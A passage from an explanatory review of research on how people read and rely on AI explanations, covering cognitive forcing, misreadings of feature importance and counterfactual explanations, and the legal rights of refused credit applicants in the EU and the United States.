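The best-known remedies, called cognitive forcing, try to make people think before they accept advice. A system can ask for the person's own answer first, make them wait for the advice, or show the advice only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these designs with 199 people in 2021. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but also how often they followed correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

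The net effect of a remedy again depends on how often the system is right. If it is right 80% of the time, a remedy that lowers acceptance of right advice by 2 percentage points must lower acceptance of wrong advice by more than 8 points to raise accuracy.

Deciding before seeing the advice does not reliably protect a correct answer. The people who judged car prices decided first, and they still gave up more correct answers than they gained. The people who judged attacks on drones also decided first, and those with a chatbot rarely kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice straight away, so deciding first may still have reduced the number of correct answers lost. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, cite warnings from several studies that apparent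 gains from having people decide first may only reflect closer agreement with the AI, including when it is wrong.

Forced delays change the effort side of the formula, because someone who has to wait anyway saves no time by not checking. But the delay is the same for right and wrong advice, and half a minute on each of 100 applications would take 50 minutes of a clerk's day. A delay would also defeat the purpose of a fall alert, and it wouldn't help people who lack the knowledge to judge the reason, such as those who saw the chemical app.

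In 2025, De Jong and colleagues proposed partial explanations as another form of cognitive forcing to reduce overreliance. These give only part of the reason and leave the user to work out the rest. The effort account suggests that it matters which part is left out. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a highlighted route that stopped where the AI had gone through a wall, so the gap exposed the error. A gap that only adds work could instead make checking less attractive.

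Another option is to explain less often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low and the main danger is underreliance. The paper's hypothesis is that this would reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance. The system would first have to detect how much the user trusts it, which is difficult to do from a single decision in the middle of the night.

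Some researchers hope to match explanations to the person. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) found signs that people who enjoy effortful thinking examine explanations less critically, although one might expect the opposite. They reanalysed decisions by 242 people about loans and job applicants, using a questionnaire on "need for cognition" to measure how much each person enjoyed such thinking. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, local feature importance reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition from 28% to 11%, compared with rules or summaries of the model. Among those with a high need for cognition, it raised overreliance from 17% to 24%. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use the details to persuade themselves that the AI is right.

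This result comes from 133 decisions and only just reached statistical significance. The reported percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's regression table. For hiring decisions, the table implies a fall from about 81% to 62% in the first group and a rise from 67% to 80% in the second. These changes are in the same direction as the reported ones, but the rates are several times higher.

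The larger loan study, which supplied 146 of the 242 people, gives little reason to sort users by need for cognition. Its 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications, with no AI, with an unexplained recommendation, or with one of four kinds of explanation. Need for cognition made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how mentally demanding they found the task. The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect, since people followed its recommendations more when confidence was high. A lender could act on that without testing its clerks' personalities, by checking that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right.

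## What do readers infer from an accurate explanation that it does not say?

Even a faithful explanation of correct advice can mislead people, because they draw conclusions from it that it cannot support. Few explanations show which conclusions they can support by themselves. A clerk who reads "low income: −0.30" learns that income counted against this applicant. She may also conclude that income matters most for every applicant, or that a small raise would have changed the answer, though the explanation supports neither conclusion.

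### One refusal explained three ways

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) asked people about customers who want a higher credit card limit. An AI system scores each customer from 0 to 100, and the company approves anyone who scores at least 50.

The following applicant is invented and has only three inputs, so that the arithmetic is easy to check. She has used 70% of her available credit, makes 90% of her payments on time, and was last late two months ago. An average applicant has used 40%, also makes 90% of payments on time, was last late 20 months ago, and scores 54. The model subtracts half a point for each extra percentage point of credit used. It adds 2.5 points for each extra percentage point of on-time payments and half a point for each extra month since the last late payment. Her score is therefore

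54 − (0.5 × 30) + (2.5 × 0) − (0.5 × 18) = 54 − 15 + 0 − 9 = 30

and the company refuses her. She could see any of three local explanations. The last one is a curve of how her score varies with a single input, which researchers call an individual conditional expectation plot.

| What she sees | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature importance.** Credit used: −15. Months since last late payment: −9. On-time payments: 0. | Compared with an average applicant, her credit use lowered her score most, and her on-time rate made no difference. | Whether she should raise or lower each number, how far her score would move if she did, or that her on-time rate is not worth improving. |
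| **Counterfactual explanation.** "With 98% of payments on time, your score would have been 50 and we would have approved you." | That change would have been enough if everything else had stayed the same. | That her on-time rate did most to lower her score, that it lowered it at all, or that no other change would work. |
| **Curve.** A line that rises from 5 at 80% of payments on time to 30 at 90% and 55 at 100%. | Her score at any on-time rate, while the other two inputs stay the same. | How much her on-time rate contributed to the 30, how it compares with the other inputs, or what happens if two inputs change at once. |

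All three explanations are exactly right about the same model, yet they seem to disagree. Feature importance gives on-time payments a zero, while the counterfactual explanation mentions only on-time payments. The zero means only that she pays on time as often as the average applicant. The counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest change to one input, and one percentage point of on-time payments raises her score more than one percentage point or one month of any other input. She could gain the missing 20 points with 8 more percentage points of on-time payments, but to gain as much from another input, she would need to lower her credit use by 40 percentage points or go 40 more months without a late payment.

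She could also misread the minus signs. Her credit use lowered her score because it is high, while the time since her last late payment lowered it because it is short. If she takes a minus sign to mean "too low", she will be right about the time since her late payment but wrong about her credit use, and borrowing another 10% of her limit would lower her score by another five points.

### Reading what is there and noticing what is missing

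Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often readers draw conclusions that go beyond an accurate explanation. They recruited 200 people online in the United Kingdom, and 79% of them reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a home health system that uses measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to assess whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease.

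Each participant saw four types of explanation. One was a bar chart of global feature importance, which showed how much each feature mattered to the whole model. Another was a decision-surface plot, which had two measurements on its axes and used colour to show the prediction for each combination. The other two were a counterfactual explanation and the structure of the model itself, shown as either a decision tree or an equation with its coefficients. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be faithful, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused participants' errors.

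For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first. For example, one bar chart showed how much BMI and insulin affected the model's predictions, and the second statement was that increasing both would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars did not show whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.

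| Explanation | Judged correctly what it contained | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-surface plot | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

Picking one of the three answers at random would recognise a limit a third of the time, and participants did better than that only with counterfactual explanations. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to half of the statements, but on average people chose it fewer than two times in eight. Some may have expected every survey question to have an answer. (The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results.)

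Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily also mislead them most. A plausible reason is that people are more cautious when an explanation is hard to understand. Participants were least satisfied with the amount of detail in counterfactual explanations, so they may have sensed that something was missing, while a bar chart that makes sense at a glance gives no such sign. People in Cau and Spano's loan study also reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. Consistent with this, people were worse at recognising limits when the explanations described a decision tree, which looks simple, than when they described an equation.

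The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Model structure was the hardest explanation to read, yet people did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the two easy types. Only counterfactual explanations clearly differed from the others. The statements also had to differ between types, so some may have been more tempting to accept than others. Participants who were good at reading what the explanations contained were neither better nor worse at noticing what was missing.

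Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood an explanation. When the explanation gave enough information to decide whether a statement was true, people who judged the statement correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. But people who misread an explanation that did not give enough information were more confident than those who saw its limits, though this difference was significant only for feature importance and model structure.

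People with a background in science or technology were better at reading what the explanations contained, but not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left out. People with more education did somewhat better at both.

### How people fill the gaps

For *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026), researchers interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviewees studied the same three types of explanation as in the invented case, this time for an applicant called Alex who had scored 31. With each type, they said which inputs had the biggest impact, whether a given input had helped or hurt the score, what would happen if that input increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single type of explanation could answer all four questions.

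The interviewees generally read correctly what each explanation contained. When it did not contain the answer, they rarely said so, and worked one out anyway:

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | The sign and size of a contribution show what would happen if the input changed | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual explanation | The inputs it mentions are the most important ones | 7 of 9 |
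| Counterfactual explanation | The direction of the suggested change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
| Curves | The slope or shape of a curve shows how important the input was | 9 of 9 |
| Curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 of 9 |

One person in the study by Xuan and colleagues concluded that Alex's record of paying on time mattered most because its curve was the steepest. Someone who reasoned this way in the invented case would choose the only input that made no difference to the score. The seven people who thought the items in a counterfactual explanation were the most important would make the same mistake there.

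Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term from software engineering. A programmer can use a ready-made component without knowing how it works inside, until something happens that only the hidden details can explain. Similarly, a reader can rank the bars in a feature importance chart without knowing that they compare the applicant with an average one. The reader needs that detail only to judge whether the chart can also show what to change. Since the chart hides it, people guess how the chart works, and their guess usually sounds sensible. On this account, a chart is leaky only when someone uses it to answer a question that depends on what it hides.

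All nine people in the study assumed that they could add up the effects shown by several curves to predict the result of changing several inputs at once. The researchers count this as an inference the curves support, but adding effects is safe only if the inputs do not interact, and curves that vary one input at a time cannot show whether they do.

The interviewees next saw all three explanations side by side, which together answered every question. Many still relied on the one they found most intuitive and either treated the others as confirmation or ignored them. One concluded from a curve that Alex's number of loans had raised the score. The counterfactual explanation did not include a change to that number, and the interviewee took this as further proof, although neither explanation supports the conclusion.

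A chatbot that answered questions by supplying a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. After reading a feature importance chart, one person still believed that a counterfactual explanation lists the most important inputs. The chatbot had never said that this belief was wrong, so the person took the chart as additional information rather than a correction. These results come from nine interviewees, so they show how misreadings can persist but not how often this happens.

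### From one case to all cases

Alex's curves need not apply to other applicants, but readers will find it hard not to assume that they do, because people expect a computer to treat applicants alike. In the invented case the assumption is correct, since each percentage point of on-time payments adds 2.5 points to anyone's score. But a second model could count on-time payments only for people who have used more than half of their credit. It would give Alex the same score of 30, the same three contributions, the same counterfactual explanation and the same curve. Under that model, a neighbour who has used 30% of his credit would gain nothing by paying on time more often, and none of these explanations could show that.

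Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people many cases to learn from. A moderator guided 40 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, and another 107 took part online unsupervised. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red or blue shading showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk, as estimated by SHAP. Participants could also call up more requests or make up their own and see the predicted risk.

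Six of them thought aloud as they worked. They looked for rules, often starting from a case that seemed odd, and some had trouble telling whether an odd case was typical. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, left out other inputs that also mattered. Some assumed that an effect must keep going in the same direction as, for example, the number of dependents rises, and called the system illogical when it didn't.

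All participants then answered eight questions about what the system would predict. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Participants had therefore learned something about the model as a whole from explanations of single predictions, but not much, even though they could view as many explanations as they liked.

People who receive alerts have a further problem, because they see explanations only when the system reacts. If three alerts list a sudden drop in the hallway, the daughter may conclude that the system catches every drop there, and take a silent phone as proof that her mother is safe. But the explanations contain no information about drops the system missed.

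### The feeling of having understood

Chromik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations make people overestimate their understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had found that people think they understand everyday devices until they have to explain how the devices work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is stronger for causes and mechanisms than for plain facts, such as the names of capital cities, where people can easily tell whether they know the answer.

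The online participants rated their understanding of the loan system five times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| After | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Seeing the predictions alone | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the system works | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many answers were right | 3.64 |

The explanations made people feel that they understood more. Neither writing an account of the system nor taking the test changed that feeling significantly, but seeing their test results lowered it to below where it had started. In the supervised group, writing alone lowered the average from 4.60 to 3.95. That group spent 11 minutes on the task instead of seven, so explaining may reveal gaps in understanding only to people who take the task seriously.

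The results call for caution because Chromik and colleagues had no comparison group that rated itself as many times without seeing the explanations. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that people tend to give lower ratings the second time they are asked, even if nothing has happened in between. This tendency can hardly explain the online results, where ratings stayed almost level until the scores appeared. A more serious problem is that the scale and the test measured different things. The researchers told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs, but six of the eight questions asked them to place a prediction in the right one of five bands, so someone could deserve a 4 and still fail the test.

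Meyers and colleagues reproduced the general illusion in three experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 people, although none of the experiments involved AI. They also found that trying to explain one thing, such as a zipper, made people report knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. So when people rate their understanding of a loan system lower after writing about it, they may partly be becoming more modest about their knowledge in general, rather than discovering a particular gap in what they knew about the system.

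*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) reports that merely believing an explanation is available can give people a false sense that they understand an algorithm, which can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A "Why did I get this alert?" button could therefore reassure people who never press it.

People can also learn from an explanation without feeling that they understand more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which showing people the inner workings of a model improved their scores on a test of understanding but not their own ratings of how well they understood. Self-ratings are therefore a poor guide to what people have learned.

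### Stating the limits

Stating an explanation's limits could keep people from inferring too much from it, but a complete list would be long because an explanation leaves out far more than it contains. Xuan and colleagues instead built a chatbot that addresses these limits when a user asks a question. If the explanation on the screen cannot answer the question, the chatbot tells the user so, explains why, and then shows another explanation that can. This follows research on teaching, which has found that people give up a false belief more readily when a text states the belief, explains why it is wrong, and offers a correct alternative.

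They tested the chatbot with 316 people recruited online, most of whom reported limited knowledge of AI. Half saw feature importance for individual applicants and half saw curves. Within each half, one group received the explanation with a short note on what it shows. A second group could also question a chatbot that stated the limits but offered nothing further, and a third used the full version. Everyone practised on two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. Only four of the questions could be answered from the explanation, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

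| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped with both types of explanation, and adding a suitable second explanation helped more. (Two of the overall figures for feature importance do not fit the separate results, which imply about 44% instead of 49.3% and about 72% instead of 76.0%. The total gain is about 27 points either way.)

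Anyone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, more than either group without a chatbot. For feature importance, the chatbot did more than teach people to give that answer, because accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 79.2% when it only stated limits and 80.4% with the full version. The result for curves is less clear. The reported figures imply that accuracy on answerable questions fell from about 76% to 72% when the chatbot only stated limits, but rose to 89% with the full version. A warning without an alternative may have made a few people too cautious, although a four-point difference could easily be chance.

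The groups with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, had to ask several questions about each sample applicant, and read beforehand that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and could not show. Some of the improvement may come from that instruction and the extra time. No group received a second explanation without a statement of the limits. The interviews suggest that a second explanation alone would not have been enough, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

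In the chatbot logs, about 78% of the questions that people typed or selected went beyond the explanation in front of them, which gives a rough indication of how often the problem would arise in practice. A language model classified the questions, and the suggested ones encouraged people to explore limits, so the share might be lower elsewhere. When the explanation showed feature importance, the questions it couldn't answer were most often about what the applicant could do to change the score.

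Telling people about an explanation's limits can also make it seem less detailed. People who learned only what the feature importance chart could not show rated it as less detailed than people who saw the same chart without a chatbot did. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the warning, even though the warning had improved people's understanding.

The experiment measured comprehension, not decisions. Participants did not approve anyone, apply for credit or change their own finances. They also took the test only minutes after practicing. Even with the full chatbot, they drew an unsupported conclusion on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

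## Can people who are refused use the reasons to change the outcome?

Users of the credit card chatbot often asked what the applicant could do to change the score. A refused applicant can contest the decision, for instance because the lender relied on wrong data, or change something about her finances and apply again. European law ties the duty to explain mainly to contesting. An applicant who treats the reasons as advice on what to change has to make further assumptions, and acting on even a true reason can make her position worse.

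### What the lender has to tell her

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse action notice. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in 2022 and 2023 that a lender must give these reasons even if it considers its model too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons remains. The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, although a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require explanations of consequential ones.

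In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In the leading case on what this means, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the court in Vienna that later heard the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had explained too little. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce that decision, although the agency had disclosed nothing more.

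In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation satisfies this duty. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

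An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and other scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to check the agency's account. The explanation the judges described is easier to read, but an applicant who receives only that has little way to tell whether it matches how the score was calculated.

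The GDPR right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a 2023 ruling that extended this right, so that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a separate right that requires only that a credit assessment involve automated processing. Article 18 of the directive, reproduced by LawPlayer, lets a consumer obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

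Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right for people seriously affected by a decision that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amendments of July 2026 kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 formally applies now, but people probably can't rely on it until those rules apply. Even then, under the amended text on EUR-Lex, a private lender's existing system will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly.

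Article 86 may add little for credit applicants. The Act lists systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right it grants. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the article therefore does not apply to credit scoring, and that the Consumer Credit Directive governs instead.

### Contesting the decision

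According to the Court, the main purpose of the GDPR explanation is to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it. To contest a decision, a person only needs to recognise that the lender got something wrong, without predicting how a change in her life would affect the model's output.

The applicant from the previous section scored 30 when she needed 50, and a late payment two months ago accounted for nine of the missing points. Suppose this payment was actually on time, her last late payment was 20 months ago, and the lender's record covers 50 monthly payments. She would not have found the error if the lender had told her only that her score was too low. Correcting the error restores the nine points and raises her share of on-time payments from 45 in 50 to 46 in 50, which adds another five. The lender still refuses her because her new score of 44 is below 50.

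So an explanation can help someone find a real mistake without changing the outcome. The correction still helps her, because she now needs six more points instead of 20.

Contesting a refusal can also take years. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's finding in CK's favour and the ruling from Luxembourg, which did not decide her dispute. A right that takes this long to enforce is unlikely to help someone who needs a phone contract this month. The directive's right to ask the lender for a review may work faster, but it has applied for only about two weeks.

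### From "the score would differ" to "do this"

A counterfactual explanation describes a past decision. It becomes sound advice for the next application only if three things are true:

- She can change the input.
- Changing it leaves the other inputs as the explanation assumes.
- The lender still uses the same model and threshold when she applies again.

Some inputs, such as age, are beyond anyone's control. Others change too slowly for the advice to be useful. For example, the same applicant's counterfactual explanation includes having 98% of payments on time. If the late payment was real, she has made 45 of 50 payments on time. To reach 98%, she would have to make the next 200 on time, which would take almost 17 years at one a month.

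She would qualify much sooner, because each month without a late payment improves two inputs. After 24 such months, her on-time rate is 93.2%, which adds about eight points, and the time since her last late payment is 24 months longer, which adds 12. This brings her score to just over 50 if she still uses the same share of her credit. The explanation described the model correctly, but if she had used it as a plan, she would have overestimated the wait by nearly 15 years and might have given up.

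The side effect helped her in that case, but side effects can also turn a true reason into harmful advice. Suppose another applicant has two credit cards with limits of 5,000 each. She owes 2,000 on one and nothing on the other, so she uses 20% of her available credit. Her lender's model subtracts four points for each open account and half a point for each percentage point of credit in use. She scores 47, three points short, and the reason on her notice is "too many open accounts". She closes the card she never uses.

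| | At the refusal | If she closes the unused card | If she repays 600 and keeps both cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Combined limit | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of credit in use | 20% | 40% | 14% |
| Points gained from fewer accounts | | +4 | 0 |
| Points gained or lost from credit in use | | −10 | +3 |
| Score | 47 | 41 | 50 |

The number of accounts did lower her score, and with one fewer and nothing else changed, she would have scored 51. But closing the card also halved her combined limit, so she is now nine points short instead of three. Repaying 600 would have been enough, but the notice did not mention her debt.

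Whether closing the card helps her depends on how much she owes. She gains four points for having fewer accounts, but for every 100 of debt, closing the card also raises the share of credit in use by one percentage point, which takes half a point off her score. At a debt of 800, the gain and the loss cancel out. Acting on the same notice would therefore help someone who owes 500 and harm someone who owes 2,000, and neither could tell which from the words "too many open accounts".

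### Showing what else would change

The lender could have warned her, because its software has both limits and could calculate the new share of credit in use before suggesting that she close an account. Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, built a tool that accounts for such links between inputs, for any model with a known causal structure. It shows the inputs in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the credit cards, arrows would run from the number of cards to the combined limit, from the limit to the share of credit in use, and from that share to the score. When a user changes the number of cards, the software recalculates everything further along the arrows. If the user instead sets every input by hand, the software removes the arrows that lead into those inputs. An ordinary counterfactual explanation also ignores these links, since it changes one input and keeps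 the others fixed.

Applicants seem likely to use such a tool. Hoque and Mueller interviewed ten people without expertise in algorithms about services such as credit card approval, and eight said they would keep changing the inputs to get a better decision. In a later comparison with SHAP, 18 non-experts changed irrelevant inputs 47% less often when they used the diagram. They evidently learned which inputs mattered, but this does not show whether they would have chosen a plan that worked in real life.

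The arrows in the diagram also have to be right. Closing a card simply lowers the combined limit by that card's limit. It is much harder to know whether an applicant who takes a better-paid job will lose points for having just changed employer, or how soon her higher income will reduce her debt. A tool that gets these links wrong could give bad advice, and its diagram could still look convincing.

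### When the lender changes the rules

A diagram of the applicant's finances cannot show what the lender will do next. If the applicant with two cards takes six months to save 600, and the lender raises its threshold to 53 in that time, she will score 50 and be refused again. The lender may also replace the model, or she may apply to a different lender whose model ignores open accounts. This risk grows with the length of the plan, so the late payer's two-year plan is less reliable than the arithmetic suggests.

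Applicants' responses can give a lender a reason to change the model. Suppose people with few accounts have repaid more reliably because they rarely needed to borrow. If thousands of refused applicants close accounts to raise their scores, having few accounts will no longer distinguish people who rarely need to borrow from people who closed accounts after a refusal. The lender would then have reason to give that input less weight. Low debt is more likely to keep predicting repayment, because applicants who pay off debt have less to pay each month.

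A lender could remove some of this uncertainty by promising to approve anyone who makes a stated change within, say, six months, if nothing else about their finances gets worse. The lender would then bear the risk of a worsening economy. The EU ruling does not require such a promise. It concerns how different data "would have" affected the result, and those differences need not be ones the applicant can bring about.

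### Changing the prediction and changing the world

An applicant who changes an input may hope to change the outcome the lender is predicting, as well as the lender's answer. Counterfactual explanations seem to encourage the belief that the input causes the predicted outcome. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with 93 people in the United Kingdom and Ireland, recruited online. Participants imagined a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They rated how far each of nine features went along with a higher salary, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom adopt it. The features included an advanced degree and work in a particular sector, but also an office plant, a smart watch, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse.

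One group only answered the questions. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group saw the same prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers invented the features and explanations for the experiment.

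People who saw the explanations recommended the changes more strongly than people who saw only the prediction, including buying an office plant, although ratings for the plant remained low. The explanations made no clear difference for the degree and the sector, which people already recommended. They also did not significantly strengthen people's belief that the features were signs of a high salary. The explanations seem to have changed what people thought Tom should do without much changing what they thought high earners have in common.

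Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment too small, with only about 30 people per group, so they repeated it with 271 people. The explanations again raised the recommendations. This time, half the participants also read a note. The version for people who saw explanations stated that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature correlated with a higher salary need not cause one, and that the explanations concern only those correlations. This note lowered the recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction.

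The note had its own page, and participants saw a reminder of it before the questions. A line of small print at the bottom of a refusal letter might do much less. Participants also only rated recommendations for an imaginary friend, assuming he had the money and time. None of them bought a plant, and they might have been more careful with their own money.

The applicant for credit wants the system's output, which is the lender's approval, whereas Tom wants a higher salary and not just a prediction of one. If a lender's model did score applicants higher for having office plants, buying one could get her the loan without making her any better able to repay it. A note about correlations would not have helped the applicant who closed her card either, because her mistake was to overlook how closing it would change another input.

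Gaining approval in this way can leave the applicant worse off. If the model correctly predicted that she would struggle to repay, being approved because of an office plant leaves her with a debt she cannot manage. Advice helps her more if the change it suggests also improves her finances, as repaying 600 does.

### Feeling able to act

Applicants can also overestimate how much a reason has told them. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The study divided them into four groups of 100. The first group received no explanation. The second saw feature importance from the Shapley method, on which SHAP is based. The third saw counterfactual explanations that gave the loan amount and duration at which the answer would have changed. The fourth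 saw a points system, which listed the points for each input and the total needed for approval.

All participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had the means to change their request to get the loan. They then answered two questions about which loan amount (€3,500 or €1,000) and which repayment period (40 months or eight) would improve their chances. They could also answer "I don't know".

| Explanation | Felt able to change the request (1 to 7) | Correct answers (out of 2) |
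|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 |
| Feature importance | 4.46 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 4.86 | 1.05 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 |

Feature importance made people feel more able to act, but their answers improved only slightly, which could easily be chance. John-Mathews suggests that people thought knowing an input's importance told them enough to change it, although they did not know what effect other values would have. Four of the nine interviewees in *Explanation Navigator* made the same mistake with a similar chart. A bank that asked refused customers how able they felt to act would overestimate how much the chart had helped them.

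Counterfactual explanations more than doubled the number of correct answers, and the points system increased it even more. People who saw counterfactual explanations still got only about half the answers right, even though the explanations covered the same two inputs as the questions. One correct answer may have seemed absurd to them, because the model favoured a request for €3,500 over one for €1,000.

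People who had seen counterfactual explanations did worse than people given no explanation when John-Mathews asked how other changes, such as having more approved loans in the past, would affect the decision. They averaged 0.56 correct answers out of two, compared with 0.78. They may have focused on the loan amount and duration and overlooked the other inputs. The points system raised the average to 1.22 because it covered all six inputs.

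The comparison slightly favours the points system, which explained a simpler model than the neural network behind the other explanations. John-Mathews reduced this problem by choosing an applicant for whom both models produced the same feature importance. The two models were about equally good at telling good credit risks from bad ones, so at least in this case the bank would have lost little by using the one people understood better.

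The answers that the test counted as right show how difficult recourse is, because following them might still have led to another refusal. Ignoring interest, the monthly payment on the original €1,500 loan would be about €58. Borrowing €3,500 over the same period would raise it to about €135, and repaying €1,500 in eight months would raise it to about €188. The payment's share of the applicant's disposable income would rise from 4% to about 9% or 13%. That share was another of the six inputs and had already counted against her, but the counterfactual explanations did not account for the increase because the researchers varied one input at a time. If the larger loan were approved, she would owe more than twice what she had wanted to borrow.

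### What recourse can offer

Despite these problems, applicants have good reason to want recourse. Someone who learns nothing from a refusal may give up when she is three points short, or spend months improving something that does not matter. In the invented example, the lender could have written: "Repay 600 and keep both cards open. If nothing else changes, your score will reach 50." She would be repaying money she already owed, and the lender would gain a customer with less debt. A points table would let her work this out herself and compare other plans, such as repaying the whole balance before closing the card, which would raise her score to 61.

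Lenders have some reason to object to a full table, since it may reveal a trade secret or help people manipulate their scores. Under the EU ruling, a lender cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret, because a regulator or court has to weigh the secret against the applicant's right. The objection about manipulation is strongest for inputs that people can change without becoming more likely to repay, and weak for debt, since the lender should be glad if people reduce it to raise their scores.

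Advice also helps people unequally. An applicant with 600 in savings can qualify within a week, while one who lives from one payday to the next may need a year. A reason that nobody can act on still has some value if it is accurate. An applicant refused because of her age or short credit history learns that closing cards will not help and that she might do better with another lender. If a model refuses people for lacking something irrelevant, such as an office plant, contesting the decision is a better remedy than advising them to meet the requirement.

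The experiments show that some explanations improve people's knowledge of what to change, but they don't show that refused applicants get approved more often. Tešić and Hahn's participants advised an imaginary friend, and those in John-Mathews's study imagined being refused. To learn whether notices help, a lender would have to follow real applicants and record what they changed, whether a later application succeeded, and whether they repaid the loan. Counting successful second applications would not be enough, because the applicant who pays every bill on time for two years will reach a score of 50 whether or not she read her notice.

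## What happens when the explanation is false or written to persuade?

The notice that told an applicant she had too many open accounts was accurate, and she lost points only because she drew the wrong conclusion from it. Other explanations are themselves misleading. Software can attach the wrong reason to an output by mistake, a company can choose a reason that hides how its model works, and a language model can write a convincing argument for almost any answer. Readers are more likely to notice some of these problems than others.

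### What a careful reader could notice

| Case | Example | What a careful reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reason for a wrong output | "Sudden drop in the hallway." A laundry basket fell. | The text contains no error. She may notice that the reason also fits a harmless event, or that it conflicts with something she knows. |
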